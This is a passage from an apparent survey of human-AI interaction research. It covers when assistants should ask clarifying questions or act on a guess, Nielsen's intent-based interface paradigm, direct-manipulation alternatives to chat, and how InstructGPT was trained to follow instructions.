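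*Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) reports on a week in which writers used assistants that commented without being asked. The writers chose in advance what kinds of help they might want. They felt that an offer was well timed when it suited what they meant to do at that moment, which a program cannot judge from a pause alone.

### When accuracy makes up for surprises

Accuracy made up for unpredictability best when people could carry on as usual after a wrong guess. The random toolbar succeeded at 70 per cent accuracy partly because nobody had to use it. The same accuracy may not be enough for a menu that rearranges itself or an assistant that edits code while someone is working on it, because these change what the person was relying on. Chen's students found that even easily ignored suggestions become tiresome if there are too many.

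Missed help can put people off as much as unwanted action, or more. The inbox experiment is evidence of this, despite its flaws. But its participants had to deal with every message, so they were likely to notice what the assistant missed. Kocielnik and colleagues contrast this with a film recommender, whose users may never learn about a good film it left out. Designers who rely on complaints will therefore hear more about unwanted suggestions than about missed ones, and may set the threshold for acting too high.

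None of these experiments tracked trust over months, and most measured satisfaction or disruption instead. Oh and colleagues did measure trust in the scenarios they tested, and it fell sharply when an agent booked a session without the confirmation its user had asked for. This is compatible with the inbox result, because people could ignore eight wrong highlights. They would probably have been much less forgiving if the assistant had added eight wrong meetings to their calendars and invited their colleagues.

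## Asking a question or acting on a best guess in dialogue systems

People in the inbox experiment could ignore a wrong highlight because they could see it. A caller to an automated telephone line has no screen, so if the system mistakes "Boston" for "Austin", it may book the wrong flight without any sign of the error. Designers of telephone systems therefore had to decide, for almost everything a caller said, whether the system should confirm it with the caller or carry on. The same choice arises with language-model assistants whenever a request is unclear.

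### Confirming what a caller said

Many of these systems worked by filling in a form. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a flight-booking system that asks questions until it has filled every blank, such as the departure and arrival cities, the date and the time. After each answer, it can respond in one of four ways, depending on the speech recogniser's confidence score. The thresholds in this table are invented.

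| Confidence | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | Rejection | "I'm sorry, I didn't understand that." |
| 30–60% | Explicit confirmation | "Did you say Boston?" |
| 60–90% | Implicit confirmation | "Flying to Boston. On what day?" |
| Above 90% | No confirmation | "On what day?" |

Explicit confirmation makes errors easy to correct, since the caller only has to say "no", but it is slow and awkward. *Requesting confirmation*, a design guide from the speech-software company Nuance, warns that needless confirmation can double the length of an interaction. It recommends collecting related items and confirming them together.

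Confirming several items with one question saves time only if recognition is good. Suppose a booking has five items and the system recognises each one correctly 90 per cent of the time. It will get all five right in only 59 per cent of calls. In the rest, the caller says "no" and the system still has to find out which item is wrong.

Implicit confirmation avoids the extra exchange, but a caller who hears the wrong city has to correct it instead of answering a question about dates. Corrections are also harder for speech recognisers to process than ordinary speech. Frustrated callers talk louder and stretch their syllables, as in Jurafsky and Martin's example "I said BAL-TI-MORE, not Boston". One error can therefore lead to another, and correcting a wrong guess may take much longer than asking the question that would have prevented it.

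### Clarification as a decision under uncertainty

Some systems repeated a question if their confidence fell below a threshold, unless they had already asked it a set number of times. In *On the Utility of Decision-Theoretic Hidden Subdialog*, Paek and Horvitz objected that designers had no principled way to choose the threshold or the limit on repeats. They extended Horvitz's expected-utility method from LookOut to several kinds of question.

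The DeepListener program could carry out a spoken command, ask the user to confirm it, offer a choice between the two most likely commands, or ask the user to repeat or rephrase it.

As in LookOut, whether to ask a question depends on the stakes. In the researchers' example, a program is helping someone reinstall an operating system. The user can easily go back if the program mishears the answer to "Would you like to view the next email message?" But mishearing the answer to "Would you like a clean install?" has an almost irreversible result, so the program should be much surer that it heard "yes".

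Questions also become more annoying with repetition. DeepListener let users draw a curve to show how quickly they would lose patience. In the published example, the first three requests to repeat or confirm bother the user little, but frustration then rises steeply.

The program also combined evidence from successive answers. Suppose "yes" and "no" start out equally likely, and a muffled reply favours "yes" by two to one, which makes the probability of "yes" 67 per cent. The program asks the user to repeat the answer, and the second reply also favours "yes" by two to one. If the program used only the second reply, the probability would still be 67 per cent, and it might ask again. Together, the two replies favour "yes" by four to one, or 80 per cent, which may be enough to act on.

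*Uncertainty, Utility, and Misunderstanding* (Paek and Horvitz, 1999) described an earlier prototype, the Bayesian Receptionist, which handled requests at the front desk of Microsoft's campus. It compared the small inconvenience of asking at once with the larger inconvenience of retracing the conversation later. If the likeliest goal was not probable enough to act on, the Receptionist asked the visitor to confirm it. If the probability was lower still, it asked for more information, because naming a goal was more likely to waste a turn.

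A useful question also has to address the right source of doubt. Paek and Horvitz's *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (2000) describes a visitor who asks the Receptionist to contact Fred Smith. The speech recogniser garbles the end of the sentence, but the goal is clear enough for the Receptionist to make the call. Another visitor mentions a friend on the third floor and asks whether the Receptionist can get him. The program's best guess, with a probability of about one half, is that the visitor wants directions. Since most of the doubt is about which words the visitor spoke, it asks the visitor to repeat them.

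A program can choose among questions by calculating the value of information for each, which is how much better its decision would be, on average, if it knew the answer. A question is worth asking if this gain outweighs the trouble of asking. *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) describes a conversational system that similarly weighs gathering more information against committing to one of the remaining candidates. The paper from 2000 illustrates its method with sample conversations but does not measure how often people got what they wanted, so the support for the method is mainly its reasoning.

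### Clarifying questions in search

A search engine receives the user's exact words, but a short query can still have several meanings. *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues, 2019) introduced Qulac, a dataset for studying questions that might distinguish those meanings. It contains more than 10,000 pairs of questions and answers on 198 search topics. When the researchers chose the best available question for each search, the proportion of searches with a relevant first result rose by more than 170 per cent. A real search engine would gain less because it has to choose a question before the results can be compared.

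Qulac's successor, ClariQ, also included a rating, from one to four, of how much each query needed clarification. Programs tested on it had to decide whether to ask a question as well as what to ask.

Microsoft's search engine Bing introduced clarification panes, which show a question and up to five answers to click. The ordinary results appear on the same page, so users can ignore an unhelpful question, but it can still do some harm. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (2023), a large user study by Zou and colleagues, found that good questions improved people's searches and their satisfaction, while poor and even middling ones made both worse. People's willingness to engage with a question depended partly on how difficult the task seemed and how good the search results already were, since someone who can already see the right result has little reason to answer.

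### How rarely language models ask

A language model can ask about almost anything without a programmer having to prepare the question, but early chatbots seldom asked. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues took 100 conversations each from emotional support, English teaching and attempts to persuade people to give to charity. For each turn by the human supporter, teacher or persuader, they had GPT-3.5 write its own reply to the conversation up to that point.

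They then counted grounding acts, the things people say to establish that they understand each other. These included clarifying questions, which settle what someone means, follow-up questions, and acknowledgements such as "I see". Human teachers asked a clarifying question in 3.8 per cent of their messages, and GPT-3.5 did so in 0.6 per cent. In emotional support, the figures were 3.1 per cent and zero.

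The model asked more questions when instructed to, but they were not well timed. In emotional support, follow-up questions rose from 11 to 42 per cent of messages, compared with 28 per cent for the human supporters. Clarifying questions rose to 1.2 per cent, but the model asked them at the same points as the human supporters slightly less often than chance would predict.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined real conversations with OpenAI's models, including some from Bing's chatbot. Assistants clarified in 2 per cent of their turns, and users in 6 per cent. In another dataset, people playing the part of a booking assistant also clarified in only 2 per cent of their turns, which weakens the paper's emphasis on models clarifying a third as often as people.

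Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18 per cent of their turns with language models but in 3 per cent with human assistants. The tasks differed, which may account for part of the gap. About 12 per cent of turns contained a correction or a rephrased request, but this rose to 30 per cent for turns that immediately followed another such turn.

The models often gave more than the user had requested, instead of asking a question. Shaikh and colleagues found this in 45 per cent of the models' turns, compared with 5 per cent of turns by people who played assistants.

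An early wrong assumption can also spoil later answers. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues gave 15 models the same instructions either all at once or one piece at a time. Performance was 39 per cent lower on average when the instructions came in pieces. The models tended to fill in missing details, give a full answer too soon, and then rely on that answer even when new information contradicted it. When they received all the pieces in one message, they did nearly as well as with the original instructions, so the wording of the pieces was not the main problem.

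### Why preference training discourages questions

Developers can write rules telling an assistant when to ask a question, but training also affects how it behaves. In ordinary preference training, raters read a conversation and rank several next replies, and the model is trained to make replies like the preferred ones more likely. The raters do not see how the conversation continues, so they have to compare a finished answer with a question whose benefit would come later.

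*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies the code at once but assumes that the user also wants to convert everything to lower case and discard common words such as "the". Another first asks about the user's preferences. A language model rated the first reply, which looked more complete, as more helpful. In simulations of the rest of the conversation, the user had to correct the first reply's assumptions and the final code was still wrong, while the second reply's question led to code that passed every test.

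Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that such comparisons explain why models rarely ask questions. The *Grounding Gaps* study provides some evidence. In UltraFeedback, a set of machine-generated preferences, 14 per cent of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18 per cent of the rejected ones. The study's researchers also trained a small open model on these preferences. As training continued, the timing of its clarifying questions matched that of the human supporters less and less.

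That experiment gives clearer evidence that the model's questions were worse timed than that it asked fewer of them. The finished model asked clarifying questions in 0.9 per cent of messages, compared with 0.5 per cent for the version before preference training, a difference within the margin of error. Other models trained on human preferences used fewer grounding acts overall, with an average drop of 7 per cent for one training method and 12 per cent for another.

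### Scoring a question by what follows

Zhang and colleagues changed what the raters judge. They used factual questions from Google searches for which different people had given different answers, such as a question about "football" that could refer to two sports. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. For each question, simulated users reply, each one looking for a different answer.
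3. The model answers each user, and each question scores the share of users who got the answer they wanted. The direct answer scores the share of users it would have satisfied.
4. Training favours the reply with the highest score. If a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

If a direct answer satisfies two out of four users and asking a clarifying question first leads to the right answer for three, training favours the question. Ties go to the direct answer, which discourages questions that make no difference.

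They tested the method on three small models. Llama 3's scores, out of 100, measure how well its answers matched the ones people wanted.

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 24.8 |
| Always asks, trained on example questions | 31.5 |
| Always asks, with added training on ratings of single replies | 30.9 |
| Always asks, with added training on later turns | 36.5 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on later turns | 29.1 |

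Looking ahead clearly produced better questions. Part of the gain may come from the simulation, because each simulated user had access to the answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but other replies may still have hinted at it. Such hints could help explain why questions improved the results even for searches that human judges considered unambiguous.

Teaching a model when to ask was harder. With Llama 2, the version that could choose between asking and answering directly agreed with human judgements of whether a search was ambiguous 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for random choices. It did better at recognising when its direct answer would be right.

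CollabLLM extends the idea to longer conversations. For each possible reply, a second language model plays a user with a hidden goal and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reward combines three things:

reward = success at the task − penalty for length + rating for interactivity

The penalty counts the text the user has to read and write. The training program averages the reward over several simulated continuations and adjusts the model to favour replies that lead to higher average rewards. In a comparison of settings, looking two turns ahead balanced the benefit well against the computation required.

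The best-known version of the trained model, an eight-billion-parameter Llama, passed 13 per cent of tests on coding problems, compared with 9.3 per cent for the original model and 11 per cent for the original when instructed to ask questions. In mathematics the figures were 16.5, 11 and 12.5 per cent. The trained model's interactivity scores rose much more, but it was trained partly to raise a similar rating, so that increase is less informative.

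The stronger evidence comes from 201 people who each wrote a document with one of the three models. Those who used CollabLLM were 17.6 per cent more satisfied than those who used the original model and took 10.4 per cent less time. They also took 15.6 per cent less time than those who used the model that was merely instructed to ask questions. One participant said that model "asked me the same questions over and over". A CollabLLM user also complained of having to repeat information.

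CollabLLM also asked more needless questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on about 53 per cent of ambiguous questions, up from 16 per cent for the original model, and on about 28 per cent of clear ones, up from about 10 per cent. If one question in ten were ambiguous, CollabLLM would ask about 53 useful clarifying questions and about 250 needless ones for every 1,000 questions it received.

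### Coding agents with incomplete instructions

A chatbot's wrong assumption may take the user one more message to correct, whereas an agent can spend hours building the wrong program. Models differ greatly in how often they ask without prompting. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports 100 sessions with each of three models on office tasks that lacked necessary information, with a tool available for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question came on average about halfway through the work, when they might already have built something on a wrong assumption.

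In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what newer models gain from asking questions. They based 100 tasks on real software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000 on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client who had the full requirements. It then had to build the software without further contact, and succeeded only if the software passed every test.

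The researchers compared three conditions for two of the models:

| Model | No questions | With questions | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered 62 per cent of the success that Luna had lost through missing information, and 52 per cent of what GLM-5.3 Flash had lost. Some of that gain may have little to do with understanding the client's wishes, because the tests required particular input and output formats, and an agent that could not ask about them might fail even with a sensible program.

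Of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate after asking questions, at 67 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 63 per cent and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 60, though with 100 tasks these differences are within the margin of error. Models that succeeded more often also tended to explain the requirements better in a separate test. Even when the client had fully explained the requirements, agents later gave wrong answers on 3 to 6 per cent of them, depending on the model.

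Li and colleagues told the agents to ask questions, so these results do not show whether the models would have asked unprompted. The simulated client also answered as many questions as the agent asked, while a real client might lose patience. Asking early does fit what happened in real jobs. In the original Upwork conversations, 69 per cent of the requirements missing from the first request emerged in the first quarter of the exchange.

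### One request with three readings

Suppose a user gives an assistant a spreadsheet of customers and types "clean this up". The user might want the assistant to tidy the formatting (50 per cent probability), remove duplicate rows (30 per cent), or delete customers who have left (20 per cent). These numbers and the ones that follow are invented.

If the assistant changes the original file and gets it wrong, the user needs 30 minutes to repair the damage. The assistant's best guess, that the user means formatting, is wrong half the time, so acting on it wastes an average of 15 minutes. A question that lists all three readings takes a minute to answer and removes the doubt. Its value of information is 15 minutes, for a net gain of 14 minutes.

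A less useful question would be "Do you want me to tidy the formatting?" If the user said no, the assistant would guess that they wanted duplicates removed, and it would be wrong whenever they wanted deletions, which is 20 per cent of all cases. Wrong guesses would still waste 6 minutes on average, so this question saves only 9 minutes before counting the time to answer it.

Suppose the assistant works on a copy and shows the result. The user would then need a minute and a half to notice and correct a wrong guess.

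| Situation | Average cost of guessing | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant changes the original | 15 minutes | 1 minute | Ask |
| It works on a copy and the user notices every error | 0.75 minutes | 1 minute | Guess |
| It works on a copy and the user misses one error in ten | 2.2 minutes | 1 minute | Ask |

In the last row, an error that the user misses wastes 30 minutes later, as it would in the original file. A wrong guess therefore wastes little time only if the user checks the result. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that easy corrections can make a question unnecessary, but users must also notice that a correction is needed.

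Asking a question delays the work longer when nobody is there to answer. If the assistant starts work after the user has gone home, a question that takes a minute to answer may delay the job until morning. The assistant should ask before the user leaves, or begin with work it can safely discard.

### Alternatives to asking

An assistant can state its assumption and carry on, for example by writing "I tidied the formatting and left every row in place." Like implicit confirmation in telephone systems, this takes no extra turn and gives the user a chance to object. It works only if the user reads the sentence, which is easy to miss in the fourth paragraph of a long reply. Models tend to give more than people request, so users could miss the assumption and lose the chance to object.

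A system can also offer several versions. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving more than one answer when a question has only a few possible meanings. Two short answers about different kinds of football take a few seconds to read, but three versions of a spreadsheet might take a minute each to compare, which is longer than answering a clarifying question. Several versions may still be worthwhile when people cannot describe what they want but will recognise it, as with the tone of a letter. They can also become tiresome, and one participant in the CollabLLM study disliked the original model because it "kept coming up with different options".

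Starting with a small, reversible step can reveal a misunderstanding before much work is lost. The assistant might format 20 rows of a copy, or a coding agent might build one screen before the rest of the program, so that the user has something specific to correct. But Laban's results suggest that a model may keep relying on its first attempt even after the user has corrected it. Starting a new conversation with the complete request may then work better than another correction. In one of the logs that Shaikh and colleagues studied, 10.7 per cent of sessions among people with several conversations were new attempts at a request from the previous half hour.

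An assistant can also combine these methods with a question. It could format a copy of the spreadsheet, say so in the first line, and ask whether to remove the duplicates as well. A user who wanted only the formatting could take the file and ignore the question, much as Bing's users can ignore a clarification pane.

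## Stating outcomes in place of commands: Nielsen's proposed new paradigm

Someone who asks an assistant to "clean this up" states the result they want and leaves the steps to the software. Jakob Nielsen, a usability specialist, calls this intent-based outcome specification. In *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years* (Nielsen, 2023), he argued that people had previously worked with computers in only two other ways.

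In batch processing, from about 1945, users handed in a complete set of instructions and collected the results later, as Teitelman did with FORTRAN. Command-based interaction began around 1964, when people at terminals could give one command, look at the result and choose the next. Nielsen counts graphical interfaces as command-based, since a click is also a command.

To illustrate the new paradigm, Nielsen asked an image generator for a science-fiction magazine cover showing a cowboy in a space suit on an airless world under two red moons. The generator produced four pictures in a few seconds. He estimated that the same job would have taken hundreds of commands in the 2021 version of Photoshop. He wrote that the change "completely reverses the locus of control", because the computer now chooses the steps.

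Nielsen had doubts about the paradigm from the start. He disliked the space suits in the generated pictures, and thought the tools did little to help users refine a picture over several rounds. He also warned that people who don't know how the computer reached a result may find it harder to correct, and he expected future interfaces to let users both state outcomes and click.

### The predictions of 1993 and 1996

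Nielsen had expected something like this for 30 years. *Noncommand User Interfaces* (Nielsen, 1993) predicted that computers would no longer need precise commands and would infer what people wanted by observing them. In a table of twelve differences between current and future interfaces, the computer's role changed from "obeying orders literally" to "interpreting user actions and doing what it deems appropriate". Nielsen named Interlisp's DWIM as one of the few existing exceptions to literal obedience.

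Many of Nielsen's examples involved no request. In a video game controlled by an eye tracker, the player watched the ball and the paddle moved underneath it. On an experimental naval display, users could glance at a ship on a map and then see its details by looking at a second window. Nielsen noted that eye tracking suited this task because an unintended glance did no harm. He also acknowledged that hardly anyone had tested such interfaces on users.

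In *The Anti-Mac Interface*, Gentner and Nielsen (1996) reversed each of Apple's published design principles for the Macintosh to see what interface would result. They complained that direct manipulation made people carry out every operation themselves. Someone converting a folder of images, they argued, had to work like an assembly-line worker repeating one task rather than an executive giving instructions.

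Gentner and Nielsen wanted language to play a central part because it can refer to things that are not on the screen, such as future messages from the boss. The computer would answer a loosely worded request with a list of tasks the user might mean, and the user and computer would settle on one, much as a reference librarian helps a new reader. They thought normal conversation with a computer would remain science fiction for some time, so they proposed a simplified language like those in text adventure games.

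### Nielsen's marks for his own predictions

Nielsen (2026), in *Predicting the AI Interface 30 Years Ago*, scored 23 predictions from the two papers. Both papers averaged 71 per cent. He admitted that marking his own work was a conflict of interest and invited readers to change the scores.

| Prediction | Nielsen's score |
|---|---|
| Computers interpret what users do instead of obeying literally | 100% |
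| Language takes over from pointing at visible objects | 95% |
| Users and computers share control | 90% |
| Users and computers stop taking turns | 60% |
| Variety replaces consistent design | 50% |
| Users spend years becoming experts | 25% |

Nielsen did not mark his prediction down for being late, although the 1993 paper had assigned noncommand interfaces to a generation of computers starting in 1996. He attributes the delay to both papers' assumption that people would first have to label and structure their data. Neither paper mentioned machine learning, which made much of that work unnecessary.

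The score of 100 per cent is generous. The 1993 paper described a computer that would infer what people wanted from what they were already doing, whereas chatbot users type an explicit request. Nielsen himself drew this distinction in 2023, writing that a car that unlocks when someone pulls the door handle has a noncommand interface, but one that unlocks when its owner says "I want the car to be unlocked" does not. Today's assistants are more like the librarian in the Anti-Mac paper.

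### Queries, constraints and search

Long before 2023, people could tell a computer what result they wanted without listing the steps. In SQL, a database language from the 1970s, a user can ask for every customer in Leeds who has ordered nothing since January without specifying how the database should find them. In Sketchpad, Ivan Sutherland's drawing program of 1963, a user could draw a crooked shape and require two sides to be parallel, and the program would move the lines. Gentner and Nielsen gave a similar example, an instruction to keep one bar of a chart at 37 per cent of the height of its neighbour. Search engines also let people type a topic without explaining how to find pages about it.

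Nielsen's claim of a first new paradigm in 60 years is too strong if it rests only on stating goals, since database users already do that. The larger change is how much the user leaves unsaid. When a user queries a database for certain customers, the database chooses the steps, but any correct method finds the same customers, so the user rarely needs to know which one it chose. A request for a picture of a cowboy on an airless planet leaves much of the result open, including the cowboy's age and the design of the suit. The model fills these gaps based on patterns in its training data. A search engine also has to guess what a short query means, but it usually lists existing pages for the user to choose from.

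Small chances of error add up when a request leaves many details open. Suppose there are 20 such details, and the model's choice for each has an independent 95 per cent chance of suiting the user. All 20 choices will suit the user only 36 per cent of the time. If the user specifies ten of the details, this rises to 60 per cent, but the request takes longer to write.

A language model can also translate a question in ordinary language into SQL. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) reports an experiment with 20 people who already knew SQL. Having a model write the queries cut the time for each by roughly 30 per cent, or about 212 seconds. Accuracy was 18 percentage points lower with the model, but the sample was too small to establish a real difference. A query can run without errors and still answer a different question from the one the user meant, so the user has to check the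 code or the result.

### People who cannot write the prompt they need

In 2023 Nielsen thought that half the population of rich countries was probably not articulate enough to get good results from a chatbot. He later called this the articulation barrier. It also affects fluent writers when they want something that is hard to describe, such as the shape of an object.

The figure of one half is only a rough guide, because it is an inference from literacy research rather than a measurement of chatbot users. It also fits poorly with Nielsen's argument in his 2026 review that prompting has no learning curve because everybody already speaks the language. Both claims could be true if most people can get an answer but far fewer can get the one they would have liked best.

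Nielsen cites a study of 5,172 customer-support workers by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond as evidence that AI helps beginners. An AI assistant raised productivity by 15 per cent on average and by about 30 per cent among the newest and least skilled workers. But the assistant suggested replies based on the customer's conversation, so the workers did not have to describe what they wanted. The study therefore supports Nielsen's point about beginners but does not show that they can write good prompts.

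### Wishes that form only on seeing a result

Better writing skills would not help someone who has not decided what to ask for. In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) give the example of a person who tells a language model to "Write a toast for Taylor". A fuller request would explain that Taylor is a best friend who is retiring, and ask for a heartwarming speech of about five minutes with a humorous twist and good wishes for the golf course. To write that request, the person has to do much of the planning needed to write the toast.

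The gulf of envisioning is the distance between a person's first intention and a prompt that would produce a good result. Subramonyam and colleagues divide it into three gaps:

- **Capability gap:** People may not know how to define the task so that the model can do it. Someone who wants two pages cut to one, for instance, has to decide which points matter.
- **Instruction gap:** People may not know which wording will work, since a small change in a prompt can greatly change the output.
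- **Intentionality gap:** People who have not planned the text have little to judge it against. They may accept a competent toast without noticing that it leaves out the best story about Taylor.

One answer is to ask for a draft and work out what is wrong with it, as Nielsen did with the space suits. Subramonyam and colleagues agree that this may produce an adequate result. But they cite research showing that people fixate on early examples, and argue that users may then make small changes to a first draft when a different approach would be better. In a study of artists drawing still lifes, those who handled and rearranged the objects produced more original work.

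Their argument is theoretical and draws on research into writing and problem solving, not on an experiment with language models. The caption experiment by Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos gives it some support, since people wrote more predictable captions when the keyboard suggested words. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gulf as a core problem and calls for interfaces that make models easier to guide and models that understand users better.

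### Putting direct manipulation back around a language model

People who know exactly what they want can still struggle to change one detail by prompt. In an experiment reported in *DirectGPT* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2023), some participants asked GPT-3.5 to remove the nose from a drawing of a smiley face, and the model often removed the eyes too.

DirectGPT adds direct manipulation to the same model. A user can select a word in a story and type "synonym". The program sends the model the word and the surrounding passage, with a blank where the word was, and puts the reply in the blank. The rest of the story cannot change because the model does not rewrite it. Users can also drag a shape into a prompt instead of describing it, turn an earlier prompt into a button, and undo any change.

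Twelve people with experience of programming and ChatGPT each completed 24 editing tasks on stories, code and simple drawings. They used DirectGPT for half the tasks and a copy of ChatGPT's interface for the other half, with a limit of three minutes per task.

| | DirectGPT | Chat interface |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 56 s | 1 min 57 s |
| Tasks that reached the time limit | 8% | 35% |
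| Prompts per task | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Words per prompt | 6 | 20 |
| Closeness to the target, rated by participants (1–5) | 4.84 | 3.89 |

The real difference in speed was probably larger, since the unfinished tasks would have taken more than three minutes. Masson and colleagues did not report an independent error rate, so the evidence on quality comes from participants' own ratings. Those ratings hardly differed for code, perhaps because "the first inner for loop" is easier to describe briefly than a particular word in a long paragraph.

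Three-quarters of the tasks involved changing particular parts of a text, program or drawing, which suited DirectGPT. Newer models would probably follow many of the requests better than GPT-3.5 did, but users would still need to check the results. One participant called it "basically impossible" to verify that the chat version had changed only what it should.

Later experiments also found advantages for interfaces that let people act on what they see. In *Exploring Mobile Touch Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025), 14 people lengthened or shortened text on a phone by spreading or pinching their fingers. *Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026) tested an assistant that helped people by changing the software's own screen. Ziegler and colleagues timed people as they reproduced interactive maps with visual controls, prompts, or both.

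| Study | With controls and a model | With chat or prompts only |
|---|---|---|
| *Exploring Mobile Touch Interaction* | 56 s | 135 s |
| *Beyond Chat and Clicks* | 182 s | 242 s |
| Ziegler and colleagues (medians) | 7 min 11 s | over 30 min |

Only half of Ziegler's participants finished the map by prompting GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Those who used visual controls without prompts were the fastest, with a median of 5 minutes 17 seconds, so adding a language model did not save time on this task. In *Beyond Chat and Clicks*, people got every task right with on-screen help and 92 per cent right with a chat assistant, a difference within the margin of error. An agent working alone got only 79 per cent right.

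Chat does have advantages for simple requests. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared a chatbot with a dashboard for making decisions in industrial tasks. The chatbot was faster for the easier task, but its advantage disappeared when people had to combine more information. Neither interface was more accurate overall.

Masson's participants, like Ziegler's, had a fixed target to reproduce. *DimSteer* (2026) describes an interface for people who don't yet know what they want. It generates several answers to one prompt, finds how their style varies and turns the differences into sliders. A user who had never thought about how formal an email should be might then realize that formality can be adjusted. Shneiderman's proposed control panel would likewise show people choices they might not think to request.

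### What the system may assume, optimise and execute

In *Intent by Discovery*, Nielsen still describes the move to stated outcomes as the first major shift in 60 years, but he now expects the request to include much more. He argues that a usable intent includes the desired outcome, the constraints on how to reach it, and a "delegation boundary" that defines what the system may do. "Plan my Chicago trip" gives only the outcome. A usable request would also include the budget, which meetings cannot move, and whether the system may buy tickets or only prepare options.

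Nielsen writes that users must be able to express what the system may "assume, optimize, and execute". For example, a travel agent program might assume that the user wants to leave from the nearest airport, optimise for price by choosing a flight that lands at midnight before an early meeting, and buy a non-refundable ticket. With better knowledge of the traveller's habits, the program could choose the right airport and avoid the midnight arrival, but it would still need permission to spend the money.

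Users of Kasbah, the trading system from Maes's group, already gave this kind of instruction in the 1990s when they set an agent's price limit and deadline. A trip has many more details to settle, and the traveller may not think of all of them beforehand.

Nielsen therefore wants systems to support "intent by discovery", in which people learn what they want by reacting to alternatives. They might choose between two versions, keep the parts they like while exploring changes, or cut down a draft that contains too much. After seeing three itineraries, the Chicago traveller might realise that avoiding a dawn flight is worth an extra $100. In his 2026 review, Nielsen concedes that the papers of the 1990s assumed users already knew what they wanted.

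Nielsen's proposal shares the main premise of the gulf of envisioning but offers a different remedy. Subramonyam and colleagues recommend tools that help people plan, for instance by asking who the audience is. Nielsen also wants systems to ask clarifying questions, but he relies heavily on showing people results. If people fixate on early examples, several similar drafts could narrow their ideas, while very different ones might widen them. Nielsen presents these designs as predictions and reports no tests of them.

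Nielsen's advice on long jobs contains a conflict. He says that an agent working for hours should never guess what the user intends. It should ask questions first, then agree on a "run contract" that covers the expected time, a cost limit, what counts as finished, and actions it will not take. But people who discover what they want by seeing results cannot fully define "finished" in advance, and no contract can cover every detail. His suggestion that the agent show partial results early is more practical, if someone is there to look at them.

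Nielsen's largest concession is on control, where he now calls the loss of direct manipulation "one of the major regressions" of chat-based AI. He wants users to see and rearrange a plan before the system carries it out, receive a list of what it changed, and edit the result directly. This proposal develops his 2023 forecast of a combined interface, but it largely contradicts the claim that control reverses completely. The system would propose the flights, but the traveller would still set the limits, change the plan and decide whether to buy.

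Nielsen still expects graphical controls to become a "fallback layer" for corrections and unusual cases. Ziegler's map-makers, however, used these controls for nearly all their edits even when they could write prompts, although people arranging a trip may be happier to delegate the details.

The traveller also has to supply more information than the original request contained. Nielsen proposes that systems store people's preferences in a profile that users can inspect and correct. The traveller would then not have to repeat a preference for an aisle seat, but the budget and the fixed meetings may change with every trip.

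## How language-model assistants are told to read instructions

Nielsen wants users to define what a system may assume. Few people spell this out in their requests, so the developers of language-model assistants set the defaults, first through training and more recently through long written rules.

### From continuing text to following instructions

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. Given an instruction, a model with only this training continues the text rather than carrying out the instruction literally or inferring what the user wants. When OpenAI asked GPT-3, its 2020 model, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced similar requests, such as one to explain gravity to a six-year-old. This is a sensible continuation, since such a line might well come from a list of exercises.

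To get useful work from GPT-3, people wrote the start of a document that would naturally continue with the text they wanted. In an example from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a parent explains that a child has asked what a passage means, copies out the passage, and writes that they rephrased it in plain terms. The prompt ends with a colon, where the simple version would start.

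OpenAI trained GPT-3 to respond to instructions directly, and called the result InstructGPT. The training had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good replies to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict these rankings.
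3. The first model wrote replies to about 31,000 prompts, and training made replies with high predicted scores more likely.

The reward model gives each reply a score, r, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a rater will prefer one reply to the other:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance. A lead of one point raises it to 73 per cent, and a lead of two points to 88 per cent. The third step also penalises the model for drifting too far from the one produced by the first step, because it can otherwise learn to produce odd replies that score well without being good.

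Contractors preferred InstructGPT's replies over GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen introduction with examples. They even preferred InstructGPT to the full GPT-3 when InstructGPT had less than a hundredth as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. GPT-3 could probably do many of the tasks already, but people had to write their requests as unfinished documents.

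### What InstructGPT's raters were told

The raters could not ask the people who wrote the prompts what they wanted. OpenAI told its contractors, about 40 people, to infer the intent as well as they could and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear.

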